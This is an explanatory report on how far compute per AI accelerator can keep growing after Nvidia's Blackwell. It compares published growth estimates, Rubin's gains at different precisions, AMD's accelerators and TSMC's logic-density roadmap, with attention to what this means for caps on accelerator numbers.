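# Physical limits on compute growth per AI accelerator after Blackwell

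## What is compute per accelerator, and which factors set it?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks and sold as one packaged unit. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known examples. An accelerator's compute is the number of arithmetic operations it can perform each second. This number has risen steeply over recent generations of Nvidia's data-centre chips, from Hopper to Blackwell to Rubin in 2026.

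How fast compute per accelerator rises matters for proposals to limit AI by international agreement. One simple kind of limit, a unit cap, would fix how many accelerators the world may produce. If each new accelerator computes more than the last, the same number of chips provides more computing, so the cap becomes less restrictive even if everyone complies. How quickly that happens depends on how many more operations engineers can get out of one accelerator.

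### From transistor to package

A transistor is an electrical switch. Small groups of transistors form logic gates, and gates form the circuits that add and multiply numbers. Most of a neural network's work is multiplying large grids of numbers, or matrices, which requires many additions and multiplications. Nvidia therefore builds circuits called Tensor Cores, each of which multiplies small matrices in a single instruction. Four Tensor Cores, with some other arithmetic circuits and a little fast memory, make up a streaming multiprocessor (SM), the block that Nvidia repeats across the chip. Blackwell Ultra, an upgraded Blackwell, has 160 SMs and 208 billion transistors, according to Nvidia. A good part of those transistors store data, move it around the chip or connect the chip to the outside, rather than do arithmetic.

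Manufacturing starts with a blank silicon wafer 12 inches across. A film that Nvidia showed at a conference in October 2025, transcribed in *NVIDIA at GTC October*, describes the steps that follow. Hundreds of rounds of processing build up the transistors layer by layer, and lithography machines print the patterns with ultraviolet light. One exposure covers at most about 858 square millimetres. This area, called the reticle limit, sets the size of the largest ordinary die (a die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer). The factory cuts the wafer up, tests the dies and keeps the good ones. Meanwhile, memory makers stack thin memory dies to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

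In the last stage, advanced packaging, the factory mounts compute dies and memory stacks side by side on a layer of silicon that carries fine wiring between them. The film shows 32 Blackwell dies and 128 memory stacks going onto one layer, which become 16 packages with two dies and eight stacks each. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (2025) points out that packaging lets designers build a chip that is effectively larger than a single die. Blackwell's two dies exchange data at 10 terabytes per second, and software treats them as a single processor.

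### Is that one GPU or two?

A Hopper package contains one compute die, so counting GPUs by die or by package gives the same number. A Blackwell package contains two, and Nvidia has changed its definition of a GPU twice. It first called the two-die package one GPU and named a rack with 72 packages NVL72. In March 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that this "was wrong" and that from then on "each GPU die is a GPU", according to the transcript in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*. The planned Rubin rack was then named NVL144, although it still held 72 packages (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025, *NVIDIA GTC 2025*). *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia went back to the name NVL72 in late December 2025. Nvidia's technical account of Rubin from July 2026 again describes the GPU as two dies in one package.

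Counting dies instead of packages can change a conclusion. In October 2025, Huang compared 4 million Hopper GPUs, over that generation's whole life, with 20 million Blackwell and early Rubin GPUs. He counted each die as a GPU, and Hopper has one die per package while the later chips have two. The number of dies therefore rose fivefold, but the number of packages rose only two and a half times, from 4 million to 10 million.

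Product names don't reliably indicate how much silicon an accelerator contains either. Patel and colleagues describe a single-die version of Nvidia's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) that has the same name as the two-die version but half the silicon. In March 2026, The Decoder described Rubin Ultra, due in 2027, as four compute dies in one GPU. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design*, relays a Taiwanese report that Nvidia will instead put two packages of two dies each on one board, with no loss of compute. That would double the number of units without changing the amount of silicon. From here on, "per accelerator" means per package, because factories ship packages and inspectors could count them most easily.

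### What peak FLOP/s counts

Compute is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, where "floating-point" refers to the way computers store fractional numbers. The basic step in a matrix multiplication is to multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total. By industry convention, this multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Federal Register, 2023), a US export control rule, uses the same convention and rates a chip by its theoretical peak, summed over all its processing units. Real workloads fall short of that peak because circuits often wait for data.

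Sparsity can make a quoted peak misleading. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the speed these chips would reach if a fixed share of the numbers were zeros. Nvidia's H100, the main Hopper product, has a dense peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) at 16 bits and an advertised sparse peak of 1,979. Patel and colleagues say no one uses the sparse mode. The export rule uses dense values, which are also the sensible basis for comparing generations.

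The other factor is precision, the number of bits that store each value. A multiplier for 4-bit numbers is much smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, so more of them fit on a die, and a chip's peak can double each time the bits halve. A FLOP/s figure is therefore incomplete without its precision. To account for this, the US rule multiplies the operation rate by the bit length to get a score called total processing performance. Its 2023 threshold of 4,800 corresponds to 300 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) still uses the score, with a threshold of 21,000 for some exports.

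### The transistor ceiling

Peak FLOP/s follows from five quantities:

peak FLOP/s = compute dies × area per die × transistors per unit of area × operations per transistor per cycle × clock rate

The first three terms multiply to give the number of transistors in the package. The clock rate is the number of steps the circuits take per second. The equation is true by definition, so any gain in peak compute has to show up in at least one of the five terms. Most of these terms are on public record. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) compiles transistor counts, die sizes, densities, clocks and peak rates across Nvidia generations.

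Chu and colleagues report that each of Rubin's 224 SMs can do 32,768 multiply-accumulates on 4-bit numbers per cycle, and that the package runs at 2.38 billion cycles per second. Each multiply-accumulate counts as two operations, so the package does about 14.7 million operations per cycle. That comes to 35 petaFLOP/s (thousand trillion operations per second), which matches the official dense figure.

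| | Blackwell | Rubin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per package | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6 |
| 4-bit operations per million transistors per cycle | 25 | 44 | 1.7 |
| Clock rate | 1.90 GHz | 2.38 GHz | 1.25 |
| Dense 4-bit peak | 10 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s | 3.5 |

Both packages hold two compute dies, each about as large as can be printed, so the first two terms of the identity barely changed. Denser transistors account for most of the change in the first row, and small extra dies for input and output may account for some of the rest.

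Operations per transistor per cycle is the least familiar term, and it mixes two different sources of progress. It helps to split it:

operations per transistor per cycle = 16-bit operations per transistor per cycle × speed-up from using fewer bits

The 16-bit term depends on chip design, and rises when engineers give arithmetic a larger share of the die or arrange the multipliers better. Patel and colleagues explain, for instance, that larger grids of multipliers reuse each piece of data more often and need less control circuitry. The speed-up term reflects precision. For Rubin, Nvidia doubled the width of the Tensor Cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers only. Peak 16-bit throughput rose about 1.6 times, no faster than the transistor count, while 4-bit throughput rose 3.5 times.

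The split is an accounting device, and the two parts interact in practice. Blackwell Ultra has the same two dies, 208 billion transistors and 8-bit peak of 5 petaFLOP/s as Blackwell, but its 4-bit peak is 15 petaFLOP/s instead of 10. According to Patel and colleagues, Nvidia made room for the extra 4-bit compute by removing many of the 64-bit units that scientific computing needs. The gain came from a design decision but applied only to 4-bit work.

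### The power ceiling

Every operation uses energy, to switch transistors and to move data along wires. Power is energy per second, so a chip that can draw only so many watts can do only so many operations:

FLOP/s ≤ power ÷ energy per operation

Shrinking transistors once raised this ceiling almost automatically. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard showed that if voltage falls in step with a transistor's dimensions, the power per unit of area stays constant. A chip of the same size could then hold more transistors, switch them faster and run no hotter. According to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016), this ended because designers raised clock rates faster than Dennard's rule allowed and lowered voltages more slowly, and then voltages essentially stopped falling. As a result, designers can no longer power an entire chip and keep its temperature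 within safe bounds, according to *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (2024). Engineers call this problem dark silicon.

Power limits an accelerator's compute, but the power limit is partly a design choice. Nvidia raised it from 700 watts for Hopper to as much as 1,200 for Blackwell and 2,300 for Rubin, which partly explains how it kept raising peak compute. *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) had expected specialised chips to hit an "accelerator wall" in the near future, where progress would stall. It cited an estimate that a chip at the 5-nanometre generation could hold 100 billion transistors, close to the roughly 104 billion on each Blackwell die, but not use them all.

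An accelerator's compute can be no higher than the lower of the two ceilings. Suppose a hypothetical accelerator has 100 billion transistors, performs 20 operations per million transistors per cycle and runs at 1 GHz. Its transistor ceiling is 2 petaFLOP/s. If it can draw up to 1,000 watts and each operation takes 0.4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), its power ceiling is 2.5 petaFLOP/s. The transistor ceiling is lower, so the chip can deliver at most 2 petaFLOP/s.

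Its successor has twice as many transistors, and a better manufacturing process cuts the energy per operation by a fifth, to 0.32 picojoules. The transistor ceiling doubles to 4 petaFLOP/s, but the power ceiling rises only to about 3.1. Power is now the limit, so output grows by 56% instead of 100%. Running all the transistors at full speed would take 1,280 watts. With less power, part of the chip must sit idle, or all of it must run at a slower clock.

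A higher clock speed raises the transistor ceiling but lowers the power ceiling, because faster switching generally takes a higher voltage, and the energy of a switch grows roughly with the square of the voltage. Nvidia offers Rubin with power profiles of 1,800 and 2,300 watts, for example, and Chu and colleagues report that the higher one adds 20% to a rack's power draw while performance rises by much less.

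Lower precision and specialised circuits help with both limits because they get more operations out of each transistor and use less energy per operation. They do less to reduce the energy spent moving data, which can be large. *Dark Memory* attributed around half of an ordinary processor's power to the on-chip memory system.

### Growth under a unit cap

Under a unit cap, permitted compute equals the number of accelerators allowed multiplied by the compute of each, so it grows in proportion to compute per accelerator. Without a cap, both numbers grow. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, from 1.6 times as many chips and 1.6 times the performance per chip. Freezing the number of chips would stop only the first kind of growth. If performance per chip kept growing 1.6 times a year, a yearly quota of a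 million accelerators would provide more than ten times as much compute after five years. A unit cap also gives producers a reason to put more silicon into each accelerator. Caps on wafers or FLOP/s would behave differently.

An annual growth factor g converts into a doubling time like this:

doubling time in years = ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For a factor of 1.6, ln g is 0.470 and the doubling time is about a year and a half. To go from two products to an annual factor, take the root: a chip four times as fast as one from three years earlier implies a factor of 4^(1/3), or about 1.59 a year. Small differences in the factor compound into large ones.

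| Annual growth factor | Doubling time | Growth over 5 years | Growth over 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.3 years | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 1.2 | 3.8 years | 2.5× | 6.2× |
| 1.4 | 2.1 years | 5.4× | 29× |
| 1.6 | 1.5 years | 10× | 110× |

The terms of the identity multiply, so their growth factors do too. If density grew by a factor of 1.15 a year and operations per transistor by a factor of 1.2, with everything else fixed and enough power available, peak compute would grow by a factor of 1.38 a year. If one of the two then stalled, the other would have to grow by a factor of 1.38 a year to maintain that rate.

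### Physical, manufacturing and economic limits

Physical law, current manufacturing capability or price may limit the growth of any of these terms, and which limit applies matters for a forecast.

A physical limit holds however much anyone spends. One such limit is the size of atoms. *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018) noted that the silicon lattice spacing is about 0.5 nanometres, so a 10-nanometre feature is only about 20 atoms wide. The paper expected dimensions to stop shrinking within a few more generations. Names such as "10 nm" no longer measure any actual part of a transistor, so the calculation is less precise than it looks, but the size of atoms still limits how small features can get.

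A manufacturing limit reflects current machines and methods. The reticle limit is one, since it comes from the optics of lithography machines and not from a property of silicon. Warping is another, since very large packages can bend under heat and mechanical stress, which ruins some of them. Zuhair gives this as a likely reason for the reported change to Rubin Ultra. Engineers do overcome these limits, though often late and at some cost.

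An economic limit applies when something can be built but isn't worth the cost. *Trends in Processor Architecture* notes that a specialised circuit costs more per use because fewer applications share its design cost. Economics also affects power use. According to Chu and colleagues, several large cloud companies and AI labs run their GPUs below the maximum wattage to get more work from each watt. Economic limits change with demand, and a unit cap would change demand, because a buyer limited to a fixed number of accelerators would find it worth paying much more to make each one faster.

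## How fast has compute per accelerator grown, and did Rubin keep the pace?

Published estimates of growth in compute per accelerator range from 36% to 138% a year. Over five years, the lowest rate would multiply compute by almost 5 and the highest by about 76. The estimates draw on many of the same chips, and most of the gap comes from how the researchers counted. The choice of measure matters even more for Rubin, which Nvidia began shipping in volume in the second half of 2026, because its peak compute rose far more at 4-bit precision than at 16-bit.

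### The main estimates

The lowest growth figure comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found that peak 32-bit performance doubled every 2.3 years. This held both for 47 accelerators common in machine learning experiments between 2010 and 2023 and for 1,948 general GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. Only eight of the accelerators had a figure for 16-bit performance on tensor cores, too few for a trend line, so the study reported their speed separately, relative to ordinary 32-bit operations. The 16-bit tensor operations were about 8 times faster on average, and about 15 times faster on the H100. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) used a larger Epoch dataset of more than 170 accelerators and found that 16-bit performance rose 36% a year.

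A group at MIT found a rate nearly twice as high. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* fits an exponential curve to the peak dense performance of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. Across the whole set, 16-bit performance grew by 62.3% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. For only the fastest GPU of each year, it grew by 68.7% a year, doubling every 1.32 years. Intel's desktop processors improved only a little faster in the late 1990s, before voltages stopped falling.

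*Trends in AI Supercomputers*, the source of the 1.6-times-a-year figure in the previous section, looked at chips that organisations had installed. It covers 57 systems that started up between January 2019 and March 2025 and ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they did. The 90% confidence interval for growth per chip is 1.5 to 1.7 times a year. For AI chips in general, the study gives a lower rate of 1.38 times a year at 16 bits, with an interval of 1.28 to 1.48. It attributes the difference to the largest systems using leading chips rather than average ones.

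Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes the fastest growth of all. It is an observation that Nvidia has revised as new chips came out, rather than a trend fitted to a full dataset. The 2024 version runs from the P100 of 2016, at 19 teraFLOP/s, to Blackwell's B200, at 20,000 teraFLOP/s. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or 138% a year by the MIT group's calculation.

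| Estimate | Chips | What it measures | Annual growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman | More than 170 accelerators | 16-bit | 36% | 2.3 years |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Chips in leading AI supercomputers | 16-bit | 60% | 1.5 years |
| *How Much Progress*, all GPUs | 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs | 16-bit, with Tensor Cores | 62% | 1.4 years |
| *How Much Progress*, top GPUs | Fastest Nvidia GPU each year | 16-bit, with Tensor Cores | 69% | 1.3 years |
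| Huang's law | Five Nvidia generations | Lowest precision each chip supports, with sparsity | 138% | 0.8 years |

### Why the estimates differ

Huang's law is the easiest to break down because it depends on just two chips. The P100 figure counts 16-bit operations, while the B200 figure counts 4-bit operations with sparsity. The table below removes these differences one at a time, and then two more that also affect the other studies.

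| Comparison | Gain | Years | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 at 16 bits to B200 at 4 bits with sparsity | 1,053× | 8 | 138% |
| The same, without sparsity | 526× | 8 | 119% |
| The same, with 16 bits at both ends | 132× | 8 | 84% |
| Starting from the V100 of 2017, the first chip with Tensor Cores | 20× | 7 | 53% |
| The same, counting one B200 die instead of two | 10× | 7 | 39% |

In the last row, the growth rate under Huang's law is very close to Epoch AI's trend, although the row still covers Nvidia's fastest chips over nearly the same years.

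Mixing precisions is the hardest of these choices to defend in a forecast. A buyer in 2024 who could use 4-bit numbers did get the extra speed. But a chip that has gone from 16 bits to 4 can halve the bit width only twice more, to 2 bits and then 1, and the MIT group calls it implausible that bit widths can keep falling.

Tensor Cores explain much of the difference between the MIT and Epoch AI estimates. The MIT study fits a single trend to Nvidia's 32-bit rates before 2016, when its GPUs had no 16-bit hardware, then to the new 16-bit rates, and from 2017 to the Tensor Core rates. Together, these changes raised performance roughly tenfold within a couple of years. The group pools the rates because Tensor Cores and ordinary arithmetic circuits share limited space on the die, so a designer who adds more of one has to give up some of the other. Their example is Blackwell Ultra, which dropped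 most of its 64-bit units.

The 68.7% figure fairly describes what buyers got, but it folds a one-time tenfold jump into an annual rate. Spread over 18 years, that jump adds about 14% a year, and without it the figure would be roughly 48%. This estimate is rough because a fitted curve doesn't pass exactly through its endpoints. Epoch AI's trend line leaves out tensor cores, so it understates how much more an accelerator could do in 2023 than in 2013.

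The measured growth rate also depends on which chips are included. Epoch's dataset gives a rarely used accelerator the same weight as a widely used one. The fastest chips are a better guide under a cap on the number of chips, because a producer with a fixed quota has little reason to fill it with slow ones.

The supercomputer study avoids that problem but dates chips by when they went into service. The V100, released in 2017, made up more than 90% of installed performance in its data from 2019 to 2021. The H100, released in 2022, passed 50% by July 2024. Dense 16-bit peak performance rose 7.9 times from the V100 to the H100, or 51% a year over the five years between their releases. The study's 60% is higher, probably in part because it measures from 2019, when the V100 was already two years old.

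### Growth per package and growth per die

The last step in the Huang's law table, from two dies to one, is unrelated to number formats. *How Much Progress* counts a package with several dies as one GPU, which is also the right convention for a cap on packages. But under this convention, Blackwell's second die appears in the data as ordinary technical progress.

Compute per accelerator can be compared across five generations using peak dense 16-bit throughput. For the B200, this can be derived from Nvidia's specifications for the GB200, a board with two Blackwell GPUs, which list 10 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits with sparsity. Dense throughput is half that, or 5 petaFLOP/s for the board and 2.5 for each GPU. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis also lists 2.5.

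| Chip | Release | Compute dies | Dense 16-bit peak (teraFLOP/s) | Gain per package | Gain per die |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1 | 125 | | |
| A100 | 2020 | 1 | 312 | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| H100 | 2022 | 1 | 989 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| B200 | 2024 | 2 | 2,500 | 2.5× | 1.3× |
| Rubin | 2026 | 2 | 4,000 | 1.6× | 1.6× |

Blackwell's gain looks normal per package, but its gain per die was by far the smallest in the table. Transistor counts follow the same pattern. Nvidia gives 80 billion for Hopper and 208 billion for Blackwell, which is 2.6 times as many per package but only 1.3 times as many per die. Rubin gained less per package than any other generation in the table because Nvidia did not add a third die, but each of its dies improved more than Blackwell's had.

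In the four years between the H100's first shipments in autumn 2022 and Rubin reaching volume in autumn 2026, 16-bit compute per package quadrupled, growing 42% a year. Compute per die doubled, growing 19% a year, so a forecast of 42% annual growth per package assumes that Nvidia will keep adding dies to each package. Both rates are well below those for the five years from V100 to H100.

Buyers have also paid for part of the growth. In the MIT data, the launch price of the fastest GPU rose 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, and its rated power rose 8.6% a year. A cap on the number of accelerators would count one from 2025 the same as one from 2007, even though the newer one is larger and more expensive.

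### When did Rubin ship?

Calculating an annual growth rate requires dates, and launch announcements can come long before deliveries. *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that in June 2026 cloud companies were receiving their first Vera Rubin racks, which combine Rubin GPUs with Vera processors. Larger shipments followed in Nvidia's third fiscal quarter, when Vera Rubin generated $20 billion in revenue, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). That matched Nvidia's forecast, which Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3* described as the fastest ramp in the company's history.

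Nvidia's data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in that quarter, which ended on 25 October 2026, according to the company's results, so Rubin systems brought in a little under a fifth of the total. By the start of December, Nvidia was shipping more than 1,000 Vera Rubin racks a month, or over 72,000 GPUs, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026). Rubin is therefore well past the sample stage, but most of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in that quarter still came from other products. The average accelerator sold is slower than the newest one, and under a cap the average would catch up over the following year or so.

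Blackwell's first quarter of large sales ended in January 2025, and Rubin's ends seven quarters later. The annual rates below use this interval of 1.75 years.

### From Blackwell to Rubin

Nvidia's Vera Rubin page gives totals for a model data centre of 40,000 Rubin GPUs and marks which figures are dense. The 16-bit total is 160 exaFLOP/s (160,000 petaFLOP/s), or 4 petaFLOP/s per GPU. The totals also work out to 17.5 petaFLOP/s per GPU at 8 bits and 35 for training in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format, in which small blocks of values share a scaling factor. The page also lists 50 petaFLOP/s for running finished models, but that figure assumes sparsity.

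| Per package | Blackwell | Rubin | Gain | Annual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 208 billion | 336 billion | 1.6× | +32% |
| 4-bit peak (NVFP4) | 10 petaFLOP/s | 35 petaFLOP/s | 3.5× | +105% |
| 8-bit peak | 5 petaFLOP/s | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 3.5× | +105% |
| 16-bit peak | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 4 petaFLOP/s | 1.6× | +31% |
| 64-bit peak | 40 teraFLOP/s | 33 teraFLOP/s | 0.8× | −10% |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 2.4× | +65% |

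Compute per accelerator doubled in about a year at 4-bit precision, is on course to double in about two and a half years at 16-bit, and fell in at least one other format. Uncertainty about the interval between the two generations can't explain this spread. If the interval were 1.5 years instead of 1.75, annual growth would be 37% at 16-bit and 131% at 4-bit. With two years, it would be 26% and 87%.

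Rubin's gain also depends somewhat on which Blackwell product it is compared with. The B200 in ordinary eight-GPU servers runs a little slower than the one on the GB200 board, at about 2.25 petaFLOP/s at 16 bits, and Rubin's gain over it is 1.8 times, or 39% a year. Against Blackwell Ultra, which already reached 15 petaFLOP/s at 4 bits, Rubin's 4-bit gain drops to 2.3 times, while the 16-bit gain stays at 1.6. The 64-bit comparison is almost meaningless because Blackwell Ultra, a year before Rubin, had given up most of its 64-bit arithmetic. Nvidia lists 100 teraFLOP/s for a whole rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and a Rubin rack reaches 2,400, a 24-fold gain.

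#### Where the gain came from

Rubin has 224 streaming multiprocessors (SMs) to Blackwell's 160, a faster clock, and Tensor Cores that are twice as wide, but only at 4 and 8 bits. Each change contributes a factor to Rubin's gain in compute, and the total gain is the product of the three.

| Factor | At 4 and 8 bits | At 16 bits |
|---|---|---|
| More SMs | 1.40× | 1.40× |
| More operations per SM per cycle | 2.00× | 1.00× |
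| Faster clock | 1.25× | 1.25× |
| Product | 3.5× | 1.75× |
| Gain in Nvidia's published peaks | 3.5× | 1.6× |

For low-precision work, the factors multiply to exactly the published gain, and the wider Tensor Cores contributed more than the extra SMs and faster clock combined. The wider cores seem to have added few transistors, since the count per SM, including its share of caches and connections, rose about 15%, from 1.3 billion to 1.5 billion.

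At 16 bits, the product is higher than the published figure. Nvidia may have rounded 4.4 petaFLOP/s down to 4, or Rubin may run at a lower clock in that format. If the true gain is 1.75-fold, 16-bit growth was 38% a year instead of 31%.

The extra SMs needed a denser manufacturing process, TSMC's N3P, according to Mujtaba (2026) in *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*. The faster clock came with a large rise in power per package. Nvidia chose to use the transistors for doubling the low-precision width rather than for 16-bit arithmetic.

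### Did Rubin keep the pace?

Rubin only roughly kept pace with the slowest trend at 16 bits, the format most of the growth studies use. The table extends each trend 1.75 years from Blackwell's 2.5 petaFLOP/s to show where it would have put Rubin.

| Trend | Predicted 16-bit peak |
|---|---|
| 36% a year | 4.3 petaFLOP/s |
| 60% a year | 5.7 petaFLOP/s |
| 68.7% a year | 6.2 petaFLOP/s |
| Rubin's published peak | 4.0 petaFLOP/s |

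Rubin is only one generation, and some scatter around a fitted trend is expected. Still, a shortfall of more than a third against the MIT trend is large, and Blackwell reached its 16-bit performance only by doubling the silicon.

At 8 bits, by contrast, Rubin kept the pace. Performance rose from the H100's 2 petaFLOP/s to Rubin's 17.5, an average of about 72% a year over four years, which is slightly faster than the MIT trend for top GPUs. *How Much Progress* leaves out 8-bit and 4-bit performance on the grounds that a chip's rate usually doubles when the number of bits halves, so 16-bit growth can stand in for the rest. Blackwell fits that pattern exactly, with peaks of 2.5, 5 and 10 petaFLOP/s at 16, 8 and 4 bits. The study noted Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit rate as an exception. Rubin breaks the pattern at 8 bits as well, where it is 4.4 times as fast as at 16. The 16-bit trend is therefore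 now a poor guide to how quickly low-precision compute is growing.

Rubin falls short of Huang's law even by that law's own measure. With sparsity and 4-bit numbers, Blackwell reached 20 petaFLOP/s and Rubin reaches 50, a gain of 2.5 times, or 69% a year. Matching the law's 138% a year would have required about 90 petaFLOP/s. Rubin missed that rate because it introduced no smaller number format, whereas Blackwell gained a factor of two by moving from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

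These peaks don't show how fast Rubin trains a model. Nvidia projects that Rubin will need a quarter as many GPUs as Blackwell to train a 10-trillion-parameter model in one month. That is a fourfold gain per GPU, larger than the gain in any of the dense peaks in the table above. Nvidia sells these GPUs and its projection covers only one kind of model, so a fair test would need independent measurements. The projection could still be right, because training speed also depends on moving data, and Rubin's memory bandwidth rose much faster than its 16-bit arithmetic. That reverses the usual pattern in the MIT data, where the 16-bit rate of top GPUs outgrew memory bandwidth by about 30% a year.

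### AMD as a check

AMD's Instinct accelerators offer the best check on whether Nvidia's record might reflect only Nvidia's own choices. *How Much Progress* compares the two companies' fastest GPUs for most years from 2017 to 2025. At 16 bits, Nvidia's V100 was 5.1 times as fast as AMD's MI25 in 2017, but by 2025 AMD's MI355X was 1.12 times as fast as Nvidia's B300. AMD's 16-bit peak rose about a hundredfold in those eight years, or 78% a year, while Nvidia's rose 18-fold, or 43% a year.

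AMD's higher rate mostly reflects catching up with Nvidia. The Nvidia series starts in 2017, a year after the P100, when Nvidia already had Tensor Cores. AMD added its equivalent, Matrix Cores, in 2020, so its series includes a one-time jump that Nvidia's leaves out. AMD also moved to packages with several compute dies before Nvidia did, with the MI250X in 2021.

AMD's progress has been uneven since then. The MI325X of 2024 had more memory than the MI300X of 2023 but the same peak arithmetic rate. The MI355X then nearly doubled that rate. This is growth of 39% a year over the two calendar years since the MI300X, or about 55% a year over the 18 months between the launches. Both figures are above Rubin's 31% and below the 78% for the full AMD series. By 2025 AMD's and Nvidia's separately designed chips, both made by TSMC, were within about 12% of each other in 16-bit arithmetic rate, although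 AMD's had a power rating 27% higher. This is weak evidence that the silicon and power available to both companies now affect the 16-bit rate more than either company's design skill does.

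## How much denser can logic transistors still get?

Rubin's extra streaming multiprocessors came from a denser manufacturing process, but new processes add much less density than they did a few years ago. From 2018 to 2020, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC raised its logic density by about 23% a year. For the processes it has announced through 2029, the rate is about 7% a year. A roadmap from imec, a Belgian research institute that works with most large chipmakers, implies about 10% a year until 2038. From about 2033, that roadmap relies on stacked transistors that no factory yet makes in volume.

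### Gates, wires and cells

Logic density is the number of transistors per square millimetre in the parts of a chip that compute. Designers build those parts from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform one simple function. All the cells in a library have the same height, but their width depends on their function.

A cell's width depends on the spacing of its gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. The distance from the centre of one gate to the centre of the next is called the gate pitch. The cell's height depends on the wires that cross it in parallel lanes called tracks. It equals the number of tracks multiplied by the wire pitch, the distance from one wire to the next. A process can therefore become denser by placing gates closer together, placing wires closer together, or using fewer tracks per cell.

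Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* describes the area given by gate pitch times cell height as a widely used proxy for logic density. Patel and Ahmad (2022), in *TSMC's 3nm Conundrum, Does It Even Make Sense?*, list a gate pitch of 51 nanometres and a cell height of 210 nanometres for TSMC's N5 process. N4, a refined version of N5, reduces these to 49 and 206, which makes the area 6% smaller and matches TSMC's claim. N5 also has faster cells, with a pitch of 57 nanometres and a height of 280. These take up almost 50% more area, so a chip built for speed has fewer transistors per square millimetre than the densest cells would allow.

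None of these distances is close to 5 nanometres, and Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) calls the numbers in process names industry marketing. If they were real lengths, density would rise with the square of their ratio, and going from N7 to A14 (14 angstroms, or 1.4 nanometres) would multiply it by 25. The actual gains multiply to about 3.5. The numbers in the names keep shrinking at much the same rate, which hides the slowdown in density gains. They imply that density doubles both from N7 to N5 and from N2 to A14, but N5 multiplied it by about 1.5 and A14 is expected to multiply it by 1.23.

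### TSMC's nodes from N7 to A12

TSMC states each gain relative to an earlier process. A designer can have the stated speed gain at the same power or the stated power reduction at the same speed, but not both in full.

| Node | Compared with | Logic density | Chip density | Speed | Power | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 | | | | | | 2018 |
| N5 | N7 | 1.84× claimed, 1.52× measured | | +15% | −30% | 2020 |
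| N3E | N5 | 1.6× | 1.3× | +18% | −34% | Late 2023 |
| N2 | N3E | 1.15–1.2× (estimate) | More than 1.15× | +15% | −30% | Late 2025 |
| A16 | N2P | | 1.07–1.10× | +8–10% | −15–20% | 2027 |
| N2U | N2P | 1.02–1.03× | | +3–4% | −8–10% | 2028 |
| A14 | N2 | 1.23× | 1.2× | +10–15% | −25–30% | 2028 |
| A13 | A14 | 1.06× | | Not given | Not given | 2029 |
| A12 | A16 | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | 2029 |

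TSMC (2026) announced A13, A12 and N2U in April. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils process technology roadmap through 2029* (2026) gives the company's figures from A16 onwards. The N2 figures come from a conference abstract on TSMC's research page, *Logic*. The N3E speed and power gains come from Tom's Hardware's *SRAM scaling isn't dead after all*, which labels them as gains over N3, although they only make sense as gains over N5.

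"Chip density" describes a mixture that is 50% logic, 30% on-chip memory and 20% analogue circuits. It usually rises more slowly than logic density because the other parts shrink less. On N3E, logic became 1.6 times as dense as on N5, while memory cells did not shrink at all. If analogue circuits became 1.1 times as dense, the gain TSMC had promised for its original 3-nanometre process, the same chip would need this share of its former area:

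0.5 ÷ 1.6 + 0.3 ÷ 1.0 + 0.2 ÷ 1.1 = 0.79

That is a density gain of 1.26 times, close to the 1.3 that Patel and Ahmad report. The estimate for N2's logic comes from the same calculation in reverse. Memory on N2 is about 1.2 times as dense as on N3E, so a total gain of 1.15 times implies a logic gain between 1.15 and 1.2, depending on how much the analogue circuits shrank.

TSMC has sometimes overstated the density gains of its upcoming processes. It said that N5 logic would be 84% denser than N7 logic, but Patel and Ahmad put the real gain at about 52%. For its original 3-nanometre process, it promised 20% denser memory and delivered about 5%.

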